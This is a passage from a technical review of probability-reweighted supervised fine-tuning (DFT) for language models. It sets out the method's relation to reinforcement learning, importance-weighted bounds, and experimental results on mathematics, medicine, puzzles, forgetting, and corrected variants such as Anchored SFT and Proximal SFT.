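Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y | x) changes nothing:

Σ π(y | x) × 1[y = y*] / π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x)

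A sum weighted by π(y | x) is an average over responses sampled from the model, so the SFT direction equals

average over π of 1[y = y*] × 1/π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The policy gradient is the average of reward × ∇ log π(y | x) over responses y sampled from the model π. The SFT gradient can be written in the same form, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, multiplied by 1/π(y | x). Wu and colleagues attribute much of SFT's poor generalisation to this extra factor. It is very large when the model gives a demonstration a low probability, which they argue causes oversized updates and overfitting to rare examples.

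DFT cancels the factor by multiplying the SFT loss by π(y* | x). The training program treats this multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient, which turns out to be essential. If the multiplier could also change, the loss would be −p log p, which is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1 and highest at about 0.37. Training would then push any demonstration with a probability below 0.37 towards zero. With a constant multiplier, the direction is

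π(y* | x) × ∇ log π(y* | x) = ∇ π(y* | x)

So SFT raises the logarithm of the demonstration's probability, while DFT raises the probability itself.

The four-answer example from the first section shows the effect of this. The only demonstration shows A, and the model initially gives A a probability of 0.10. The table gives the change in each answer's score after one step.

| | A (correct, demonstrated) | B (correct) | C (correct) | D (wrong) |
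|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.90 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| DFT | +0.09 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| RL, reward for A only | +0.09 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| RL, reward for any correct answer | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.06 | −0.21 |

DFT's step exactly matches the step of RL that rewards only A, as the derivation predicts. It is also one tenth of the SFT step, so with small steps DFT would follow the same path as SFT more slowly and end with nearly all the probability on A. It still lowers B, a correct answer, more than it lowers D. Reweighting can change what a model learns only when several tokens or examples would change the same weights in different ways.

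Wu and colleagues liken DFT's uniform reward of 1 to a verifier's reward, which is also the same for every correct response. But a verifier rewards correct responses even when they appear in no demonstration. *GFT* (2026) describes SFT as a degenerate form of RL that learns only from responses identical to the demonstration. DFT also learns only from those responses.

### From whole responses to single tokens

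The derivation weights whole responses, whose probabilities are tiny. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. One of 200 tokens has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the shorter response would get 38,000 times as much weight. Wu and colleagues tried this version and found that it barely changed the model. They therefore weight each token by its own probability pₜ, and point out that PPO also applies its importance weights token by token. The update direction becomes

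p₁ × ∇ log p₁ + p₂ × ∇ log p₂ + … = ∇ (p₁ + p₂ + …)

Token-level DFT thus maximises the sum of the token probabilities. This sum is the average number of demonstration tokens the model would get right if it sampled each one after seeing all the earlier ones. Training on the exact-match reward in the derivation would instead maximise the product of these probabilities.

The two objectives can weight the same tokens very differently. If a demonstration has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9, the whole-response version weights each token by their product, 0.0081. The token-level version weights each token by its own probability, so the model learns almost normally from the first and last tokens and nearly ignores the middle one. The derivation for whole responses justifies only the whole-response version, which barely worked.

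The token-level version can also be interpreted as RL, with each position treated as a separate problem in which the model chooses one token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration. But the preceding text still comes from the demonstration, and *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) warns that averaging over the model's own choice of token does not make the response on-policy. During DFT training, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, which is the experience DAgger added to imitation learning.

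The link between SFT and RL is stronger when the model wrote the responses itself. SFT on its correct responses then has the same gradient as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, up to a scaling factor, as in the derivation behind RL's Razor. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) extends this to data that also includes responses from another source, and proves that those responses add a term that needs importance weights.

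### How hard each token pulls

The pull of a loss is how strongly it raises the demonstrated token's logit, the score from which the model computes the token's probability p. The pull is 1 − p for SFT and p(1 − p) for DFT.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, place both in one family of losses:

loss = (1 − pᵃ) / a

As a approaches 0, this becomes −log p, the SFT loss. When a = 1, it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The pull for any a is pᵃ(1 − p), which is largest at p = a / (1 + a).

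| Loss | Pull at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.5 | Pull at p = 0.9 | Largest pull at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (a → 0) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | p near 0 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.35 | 0.095 | p = 0.33 |
| DFT (a = 1) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 | p = 0.5 |
| a = 10 | almost 0 | 0.0005 | 0.035 | p = 0.91 |
| SFT without tokens below 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | p = 0.2 |

SFT pulls ten times as hard on a token with probability 0.01 as on one with probability 0.9, whereas DFT pulls nine times as hard on the more likely token. Li and colleagues call a loss prior-leaning if most of the learning comes from tokens to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, and prior-averse if most of it comes from unlikely tokens. They prove that a convex loss such as −log p has its largest pull at a probability of 0.5 or below, and a concave loss at 0.5 or above. DFT's loss is linear in p, so its pull peaks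 at exactly 0.5.

The table also shows that SFT's pull never exceeds 1, however unlikely the token. The factor 1/p grows as the token becomes less likely, but the model would sample the token only with probability p, so the two cancel. At p = 0.01, an algorithm that really sampled would draw the demonstrated token about once in 100 tries and multiply its pull of 0.99 by 100. The average would still be 0.99, but it would come from rare, large updates. SFT trains on the demonstrated token every time, so it gets the same average without that noise. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) also distinguishes the weight, which has no upper limit, from the gradient on the logits, which does.

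In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) distinguish the effective reward in the RL interpretation from the multiplier that training applies to the demonstrated token. SFT has an effective reward of 1/p and a multiplier of 1, whereas DFT has an effective reward of 1 and a multiplier of p. In practice, then, DFT scales down the updates from unlikely tokens, rather than removing a large weight that SFT had applied to them.

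Whether that helps depends on why the tokens are unlikely. Wu and colleagues suggest that some are noise, and compare DFT with a 2020 method by Sasaki and Yamashina that learns from flawed demonstrations by giving less weight to actions that were unlikely under an earlier policy. This explanation is plausible and doesn't depend on RL, since demonstrations contain arbitrary choices of wording that a model may gain little from copying. But a token can also be unlikely because it contains something the model doesn't know, and DFT learns such tokens very slowly. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a step size of 1, SFT needs three steps to raise the demonstrated token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.5, while DFT needs more than 50.

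Wu and colleagues also contrast DFT with focal loss, a 2017 method for classifiers that does the reverse:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

With γ = 2, focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss on tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 by 0.98, 0.25 and 0.01, so training concentrates on low-probability tokens. DFT does the reverse, multiplying each token's loss by its probability. Wu and colleagues defend this reversal by arguing that underfitting used to be the main problem, whereas large language models are more likely to overfit and memorise.

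RL theory alone doesn't determine which direction is right. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also starts from the policy gradient but derives weights closer to focal loss. It treats a demonstration as a response with a reward of 1 and notes that SFT subtracts no baseline from that reward. Subtracting the model's current success rate, as RL algorithms commonly do, leaves a weight of 1 minus the success rate. A problem the model solves 90% of the time then gets a weight of 0.1, and one it solves 10% of the time gets 0.9.

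*Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses inverse RL, which infers a reward from demonstrations. It proves that SFT is a special case of an inverse RL method called IQ-Learn, and extracts a reward for every token from the trained model. On this interpretation, SFT has no sparse reward to correct. Wu and colleagues write that their own RL description "serves solely as a theoretical lens", which fairly describes its limits.

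### A lower bound on expected reward

A second argument for reweighting does not depend on an exact-match reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a reference policy π₀ wrote the responses and a filter kept the good ones. Training starts from π₀, or from a model fitted to its responses if π₀ is unavailable. The expected reward J of the new policy π can then be written as an average over the old one:

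J = average over π₀ of [π(y) / π₀(y)] × r(y)

This holds if π₀ can produce every response that π can. The ratio is an importance weight, which corrects for the responses having come from π₀. For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + log u, and applying this to the ratio gives

J ≥ average over π₀ of r(y) × [1 + log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

Only log π(y) changes during training, and because rewards are 1 or 0, it matters only for responses that passed the filter. Maximising the right-hand side is therefore the same as SFT on the filtered data. SFT raises a lower bound on the expected reward, which helps explain why it often works well. RL researchers have used versions of this bound since the 1990s.

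The floor equals J when π and π₀ are identical, but it becomes looser as they move apart. To tighten it, Qin and Springenberg introduce another distribution q, which they can choose, and apply the inequality to π/q:

J ≥ average over π₀ of [q(y) / π₀(y)] × r(y) × [1 + log π(y) − log q(y)]

With q fixed during each step, this amounts to SFT with a weight of q/π₀ on each response, a method called importance-weighted SFT, or iw-SFT. The bound gets tighter as q approaches π, but the weights then vary more between responses and make the updates noisier. Setting q equal to π is therefore risky, and iw-SFT limits how extreme the weights can become. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a token-level version with weights of π/π₀ and a clipping range of 0.2 to 1.8.

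The weights in iw-SFT depend on the factor by which a token's probability has changed, while those in DFT depend on its current probability. If training starts from π₀, every iw-SFT weight is initially 1, as in ordinary SFT. A token that later rises from 0.01 to 0.015 gets a weight of 1.5, and one that rises from 0.9 to 0.95 gets 1.06. DFT would give them 0.015 and 0.95. So iw-SFT can learn from an unlikely token to which DFT would give almost no weight, but it has to keep a second model in memory to calculate the ratio.

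*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that the whole-response version of DFT also fits this framework, with q proportional to π₀ × π among the responses that passed the filter. The paper also states a theorem that DFT's bound is strictly tighter than SFT's whenever the model gives the demonstrations different probabilities.

The proof compares only the parts of the two bounds that contain log π(y). It leaves out the terms with 1 − log q(y), which are constant during a single step but differ between SFT and DFT. With those terms included, the theorem cannot hold in general, because SFT's bound equals J when π and π₀ are the same, and no valid bound can be tighter than that. The table gives the complete bounds for the four-answer example, with a reward for A, B or C and the starting policy as π₀.

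| Policy | Expected reward | SFT bound | DFT bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| After RL | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| After SFT on A alone | 0.99 | −1.15 | 0.96 |

DFT's bound is looser at the start and tighter once the policy has moved away. The corrected result still partly supports reweighting late in training, but it concerns the expected reward on the training prompts. A policy could have a high, tightly bounded reward on those prompts and still fail when the rules change.

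Zhu, Su and colleagues identify a danger in DFT too. As a response becomes more likely, DFT gives it more weight, which makes it more likely still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. They add a KL penalty (discussed in a later section) to keep the model near its starting point.

### When the demonstrations disagree

Under importance sampling, responses written by π₀ should be weighted by π/π₀. DFT uses π alone, as if π₀ had been equally likely to write every demonstration. Wu and colleagues criticise GOLD, a 2021 method by Pang and He, for a restrictive assumption of this kind, that each of N demonstrations has a probability of 1/N. But that assumption leads to weights proportional to π, the same as in whole-response DFT.

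The omission matters when the data contain several continuations of the same text. Let d(v) be the share of cases in which token v comes next. Averaged over the data, the DFT direction is

Σ d(v) × ∇ p(v) = ∇ Σ d(v) × p(v)

DFT's update is an exact policy gradient in which the reward for each token is its frequency in the data. Suppose the data continue with one token 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that reproduces this split gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always chooses the first token gets 0.6. DFT therefore favors always choosing the first token, whereas the SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the 60–40 split.

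Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* that if training solves each weighted problem exactly before updating the weights, a token's new probability is proportional to d(v) times its old probability. The odds of the first token against the second therefore grow by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in every round. The table shows the first token's probability for two starting points.

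| Rounds of DFT | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model starts at 50% | 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Model starts at 10% | 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% | 99.7% |

In the limit, the most common token gets all the probability, if the model initially gave it any. DFT gives tokens prior-leaning weights, but here the model's original preference only delays the result. Hu and colleagues also show that computing the token weights from a frozen copy of the original model leads to a fixed target, the data's proportions multiplied by the original probabilities. A model that started at 10% would then finish at 14%, which DFT reaches after one round.

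RL can also concentrate on one answer, as it did on B in the four-answer example. But with a verifier, that answer is correct and was already likely under the model, whereas DFT concentrates on whatever is most common in the data. If the most common continuation is a mistake, DFT will learn it more firmly than SFT would.

Real training takes small gradient steps and rarely solves each round exactly, so the sharpening is slower than in the table. Starting from 50%, one step of size 1 multiplies the odds by about 1.1, while a full round multiplies them by 1.5. Most long passages also occur only once in a dataset, so the 60–40 split exists only across different passages that the network treats as similar. It is hard to predict how far the network will treat them that way.

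Hu and colleagues nevertheless observed sharpening. DFT quickly put nearly all the probability on the top token, while SFT left it more spread out. Wu and colleagues found that DFT made some demonstrated tokens much more likely and others less likely. The least likely tokens were often punctuation or words such as "the" and "let". DPO and PPO produced a milder version of the same pattern, which is some evidence that DFT resembles RL in its effects.

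Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's lower forgetting to its staying close to the original model. In the training runs that Hu and colleagues tracked, DFT ended further from the original model in KL divergence than SFT did, so its gains in those runs can't have come from staying close.

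## On which tasks does probability reweighting help, and on which does it hurt?

With DFT, a model learns mostly from text to which it already assigns moderate probability. This should help when the model's probabilities are a good guide and hurt when they are not. The experiments mostly fit that prediction. DFT beats SFT by a wide margin in mathematics, roughly ties with it in medical reasoning, and can leave a model worse than before training when the material is unfamiliar.

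### Mathematics, code and images

Wu and colleagues trained five base models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions from NuminaMath. They tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems, sampling 16 responses to each problem. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
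| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT did better than SFT with every model, and its lead was largest with the two Qwen models, which were already the best at mathematics. On the AIME competition problems, SFT lowered the larger Qwen model's score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%.

SFT was at a disadvantage here because NuminaMath's solutions can make a model worse at mathematics. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained the smaller Qwen model on about 45,000 problems with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, for three passes instead of one. SFT then reached 29.16 and DFT 38.19. With better data and longer training, SFT gained most of what DFT had gained on NuminaMath, but DFT still led by nine points. DFT also kept its lead at four learning rates.

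Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found this advantage in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four versions of the solutions to about 34,000 NuminaMath problems that the model could solve.

| Source of the solutions | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| NuminaMath | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| The model itself, revised by GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| The model itself | 22.7 | 37.1 |

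DFT worked best on the model's own solutions and worst on GPT-5.2's, even though a reward model rated GPT-5.2's solutions highest. So DFT doesn't remove the benefit of on-policy data.

DFT's gains were smaller outside text mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained three Qwen models on 10,000 highly rated responses from UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts and scored replies. DFT beat SFT by 2.6 to 4.7 points on programming problems in eight languages. It beat SFT by 0.4 to 1.9 points on three tests of mathematics with images.

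### The comparison with GRPO and PPO

In one experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT also beat RL. It averaged 35.43 on the five mathematics tests, against 32.00 for GRPO and 28.66 for PPO. But Wu and colleagues trained this version of DFT on the base model's own correct responses rather than on NuminaMath's solutions. The model wrote four responses to each of 100,000 questions, and a program checked the answers, leaving roughly 140,000 correct responses. This version therefore needs a verifier and the model's own samples, as RL does, and avoids only the repeated sampling. With NuminaMath's solutions, DFT scored 31.58, slightly below GRPO.

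Ordinary SFT on the same filtered responses scored only 23.97, so the weighting still made a large difference. The comparison with RL is weaker evidence, because Wu and colleagues describe only one configuration for each RL algorithm and tested only one small model. Every test was in mathematics, so the result can't show whether DFT transfers to other subjects or preserves old abilities as well as RL does.

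### What the model already finds likely

Li and colleagues studied when DFT helps, using eight base models and 27 benchmarks. They place tasks on a "model-capability continuum" according to how well pretraining has prepared the model. They estimate this roughly by the average probability that the model gives to the demonstration tokens before fine-tuning. This was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medicine and 0.01 for puzzles that involve reading a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The table lists their loss 1 − p as DFT and gives scores in per cent.

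| Training and test subject | Model | Average probability | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.8 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.6 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

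Li and colleagues trained four models on the puzzles with DFT, and none of them solved any. On a looser measure, which gives credit for answers that resemble the right word, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 44.9 to 82.5 with SFT but fell to 10.2 with DFT. The correct tokens were so unlikely at first that DFT gave them almost no weight. *PriFT* (2026) tracked the tokens of one example during DFT and found that many likely tokens quickly approached a probability of one, while many unlikely tokens stayed near zero.

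Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in other subjects. On programming tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 63.6 to 74.7 with SFT and to 77.8 with DFT. In seven languages that are rare in pretraining data, including Swahili and Yoruba, SFT did better than DFT. Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.1 with SFT and 11.5 with DFT, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.2 with SFT and 13.3 with DFT.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen models of three sizes to follow general instructions, and had an automatic judge compare the responses. The judge preferred the DFT model's responses 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. They say that only the size of the model changed, but they also lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. The trend may therefore partly reflect the lower learning rate used for the larger models.

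An experiment with OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, suggests that a model's initial ability alone doesn't decide which loss is better. Qwen2.5-7B already answered 81.0% of the questions correctly before training, but SFT still raised its score to 91.0%, and DFT only to 86.2%. When the researchers introduced errors into the training labels, SFT dropped to 27.2%, while DFT still reached 85.0%.

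Li and colleagues put the clean version at the weak end of their continuum and the noisy version at the strong end, even though the model and the questions were the same. It would be simpler to say that DFT helps when the model's own judgement is more reliable than the demonstrations. The experiment may exaggerate the effect. Accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, which suggests that the label errors were more numerous or more systematic than the paper's description of them as small. If only a few labels were wrong at random, the right answer would still be the most common one.

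### Leaving out the unlikely tokens

Li and colleagues also tried a cruder method on mathematics tasks. They used the ordinary SFT loss but skipped every token to which the model currently assigned a probability below 0.2.

| Model | SFT | SFT without tokens below 0.2 | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
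| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

The threshold did about as well as DFT. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalisation to the factor 1/p in its implied reward, but the threshold leaves that factor in place for every token it keeps. A token with a probability of 0.2 still has five times the implied reward of one near 1. Most of DFT's benefit in mathematics therefore seems to come from ignoring the least likely tokens, and correcting the reward on the others adds little or nothing.

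Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the 10% of tokens to which the base model assigned the highest probability. This gave the largest improvement with each of three losses, including the ordinary one. The base model could already predict these tokens almost perfectly, so it can't have learned much new mathematics from them.

Two other results also suggest that DFT mainly brings out abilities the model already has. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, it passed SFT's best score within 10 to 20 updates on most tests, or after about 2,600 to 5,100 examples. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on different amounts of NuminaMath data. Its average rose from 12.6 to 27.4 with 10,000 examples, but with 100,000 it was 26.8. (These averages come from the individual test scores, as two of the printed averages don't match them.)

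One possibility is that DFT makes the model more consistent. All three studies sampled answers to their mathematics tests at a temperature of 1, so the model chose each token at random according to its own probabilities and occasionally picked an unlikely one. If a solution has 300 tokens and each has a 0.2% chance of introducing a mistake that ruins it, about 55% of solutions would contain no such mistake. Halving that chance would raise the figure to 74%, even if the model had learned no new mathematics. DFT could have this effect because it tends to concentrate probability on the most likely token.

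DFT had no reliable advantage in Li and colleagues' medical and puzzle tests, where the model always chose its most likely token. Those tests also covered different subjects from the mathematics tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. Repeating the mathematics tests without random sampling would show how much of DFT's lead comes from consistency.

### Falling below the untrained model

Zhu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model, on medical exam questions. Before training, it averaged 31.38% on three medical tests.

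| Training examples | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 29.19 |
| 30,000 | 36.02 | 33.14 |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 38.06 |

With 10,000 examples, DFT left the model worse than it had been before training. The size of the drop is uncertain because another table in the paper gives a different DFT average, 25.97, apparently for the same setup. In that table, DFT scored below two RL methods, GRPO (32.53) and DAPO (42.25), so at least in this case its similarity to RL in theory did not produce similar results.

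The same model also didn't improve at programming with DFT. Its average score on four tests fell from 20.3 to 19.8, while SFT raised it to 26.4. DFT had beaten SFT on code with Qwen models, so the subject alone doesn't determine the outcome. Wu and colleagues themselves report a failure on Natural Questions, which tests knowledge of facts from Wikipedia. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They recommend SFT for teaching new facts.

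The amount and difficulty of the data also matter. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied both using computer-generated arithmetic word problems, whose difficulty depends on the number of operations. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems with 2 to 8 operations, then fine-tuned it on problems of one difficulty at a time and tested it on problems with 2 to 20 operations.

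SFT failed in two ways. After training on easy problems, the model improved on easy tests but got worse on hard ones, which the researchers call an extrapolation gap. After training on too few hard problems, it got worse at every level because it had not learned even the training problems in a general way, which they call a generalisation gap. Each gap corresponds to a term in a bound on the test error. The term for the generalisation gap grows as training moves the model further from its starting point and shrinks as the number of examples increases. The term for the extrapolation gap depends on how much the test problems differ from the training problems, so collecting more of the same data doesn't reduce it.

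DFT had a smaller generalisation gap, so it could beat SFT when the training problems were hard and few. But it stopped improving sooner, and SFT overtook it once there was enough data. Liu and colleagues attribute both results to the greater weight DFT gives likely tokens, which reduces overfitting but limits how well the model can learn complex solutions. Sabbaghi and colleagues similarly object that DFT gives too little weight to the unlikely tokens a model needs to learn new behaviour.

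Zhu and colleagues found the reverse in their medical experiment, where DFT overtook SFT as the data increased. Both results could be right. Llama-2 started with little medical knowledge, so DFT may have needed many examples before the correct answers became likely enough to receive much weight. Liu and colleagues' model had already practised the task, so DFT may have learned quickly at first and then run out of likely tokens to learn from. No study has tested this explanation directly, and the medical scores at 10,000 examples are close to chance.

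### Other subjects, old abilities and changed rules

Most of these experiments train and test in the same subject, so they show how well a model learns from a dataset. The original dispute was about what happens when the task changes. Liu and colleagues also test on problems harder than those in training, but the results for DFT combine easy and hard problems in one score.

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models kept their abilities outside mathematics after training on it. They trained three models that could already follow instructions on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions by a much larger Qwen model. The tests outside mathematics covered general knowledge, instruction following and the meaning of pronouns in Chinese sentences.

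| Model | Mathematics: before | SFT | DFT | Other tests: before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| GLM4-9B-0414 | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 |

(The paper prints 76.5 for the first model's other tests after SFT, but its individual scores average 76.8.)

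The first model forgot less with DFT than with SFT, but the other two forgot more. All three did worse in mathematics with DFT than with SFT, and the first fell below its starting score. Wu and colleagues found the opposite with base models. Models that already answer questions reliably probably have less to gain from becoming more consistent, so the new content of the demonstrations matters more. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) likewise reports that changing the loss was not enough for instruction-tuned models when the demonstrations differed greatly from what the models would write.

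Which method causes the least forgetting could also depend on the learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that lower rates cause little forgetting even with ordinary SFT, so one result per method can't show which loss offers the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. DFT's weights also shrink its updates, so at the same learning rate it trains the model less strongly than SFT does. Even so, Diao and colleagues' results give no reason to think that DFT preserves old abilities as well as RL does.

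None of these studies tests DFT under a changed rule, such as new values for the face cards. The experiment would take little work, since Lin and colleagues have already built suitable versions of the card game and Sokoban. There is little reason to expect DFT to help if every training prompt states the same rule. SFT soon makes the move names used in training very likely, and at high probabilities DFT weights a token almost as heavily as SFT does. A model trained with either loss could then learn to ignore the stated rule.

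## Do corrected versions of reweighting close the gap?

A model trained with DFT learns little from tokens that start out unlikely, and it can move further from its starting point than one trained with SFT. Researchers have since proposed several methods to fix one or both problems. Most beat DFT in mathematics, and two preserved old abilities better than ordinary SFT. But researchers compared only Anchored SFT directly with RL, and further RL still improved the models trained with these methods.

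### Limiting drift

Anchored SFT, from Zhu and colleagues, adds a KL penalty to DFT:

loss = DFT loss + λ × KL(π₀‖π)

Here π₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and λ was 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty pushes every token's probability back towards its original value, which helps when a demonstrated token's probability has fallen so low that DFT barely raises it. If the probability has dropped from 0.01 to 0.001, DFT pulls it up with a strength of 0.001, and the penalty adds 0.00045.

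The table gives average scores for Llama-2-7B in medicine and Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics.

| Subject and training examples | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 10,000 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| Medicine, 30,000 | 36.02 | 31.33 | 33.14 | 42.01 |
| Medicine, 100,000 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | 39.98 |
| Mathematics, 10,000 | 16.73 | 16.79 | 27.37 | 28.75 |
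| Mathematics, 30,000 | 19.13 | 18.60 | 27.66 | 27.58 |
| Mathematics, 100,000 | 19.15 | 19.22 | 26.84 | 30.50 |

(The mathematics averages come from the individual test scores, as four of the printed ones don't match them.)

With 10,000 medical examples, DFT alone and plain SFT with the penalty both left the model below its original score of 31.38, while DFT with the penalty gained more than ten points. The penalty's failure on plain SFT is hard to explain, because a λ of 0.05 is mild. For a single token trained in isolation, it would stop both SFT and DFT at a probability of about 0.95 instead of 1. Unless the SFT runs used a much larger λ, the penalty should have left SFT close to its usual score.

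Anchored SFT also gained nothing from ten times as much medical data, which suggests that it mostly helped Llama use knowledge it already had. Its advantage in programming was small, with an average of 27.0 against 26.4 for SFT. *PriFT* tested it on mathematics, where it tied with DFT on one model and trailed it by 1.4 points on another.

The penalty needs a frozen copy of the original model in memory, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by 24%. Training a small LoRA add-on removes the need for this copy, because switching off the add-on restores the original model. That version used 41 gigabytes and scored 39.45 in medicine.

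*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* limits drift by clipping, as PPO does. For each demonstrated token it maximises

min(r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)), where r = π(token) / π_old(token)

π_old is a recent copy of the model, which the training program keeps replacing. With ε at 0.28, a token at 0.01 stops contributing once it reaches 0.0128 and starts again when the copy changes. It would need at least 16 such rounds to reach 0.5. A token above 0.78 never reaches the limit. Every token starts each round with a weight of 1, so the method slows the learning of unlikely tokens without ignoring them.

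The researchers trained two instruction-tuned models on long mathematical reasoning and tested them on seven benchmarks in other areas. These include IFEval, which measures instruction following, and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Average of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.0 | 73.9 | 66.1 | 59.9 |
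| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 48.0 | 54.4 | 63.1 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT with KL penalty | 47.1 | 55.4 | 61.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 73.0 | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Short SFT, then Proximal SFT | 48.2 | 55.1 | 66.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 20.1 | 78.1 | 55.1 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 36.8 | 33.5 | 67.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT with KL penalty | 34.5 | 34.2 | 67.0 | 49.3 |
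| Llama-3.1-8B | Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short SFT, then Proximal SFT | 38.4 | 33.1 | 68.6 | 53.5 |

Proximal SFT scored about one point lower than SFT in mathematics but kept most of the instruction-following ability that models lost under SFT. Starting with a short period of ordinary SFT improved the mathematics scores but removed the instruction-following benefit. Some of the measured loss in instruction following may be due to truncation, since the IFEval test cut responses off at 4,096 tokens and the models had learned to reason at length. When IFEval is excluded, Proximal SFT's lead over SFT on tests outside mathematics falls from 3.4 to 0.8 points for Qwen and from 8.8 to 4.2 for Llama.

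### Taking the weights from a frozen model

DFT calculates its weights from the model it is training, so tokens that start out likely keep gaining weight. *PriFT* measured this feedback loop in Llama-2-7B during DFT on 10,000 medical questions. It sorted the tokens of 64 held-out examples into five equal groups by their original probability. Probabilities soon approached one in the groups that started highest and fell towards zero in the lowest. Ordinary SFT showed the same pattern more weakly.

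PriFT breaks the loop by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. One version, PriFT-prob, weights each token by its probability under the frozen model. The other, PriFT-mass, keeps a demonstrated token at full weight if the frozen model's probabilities for it and all other tokens that are no more likely add up to at least 0.5, and drops it otherwise. The most likely token is always kept, even at a probability of 0.3, because its total is 1. A token at 0.3 is dropped if another token is at 0.6, because its total is 0.4.

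The reference has to be the original model. Training it first with DFT on just 2,000 examples made its weights clearly less useful.

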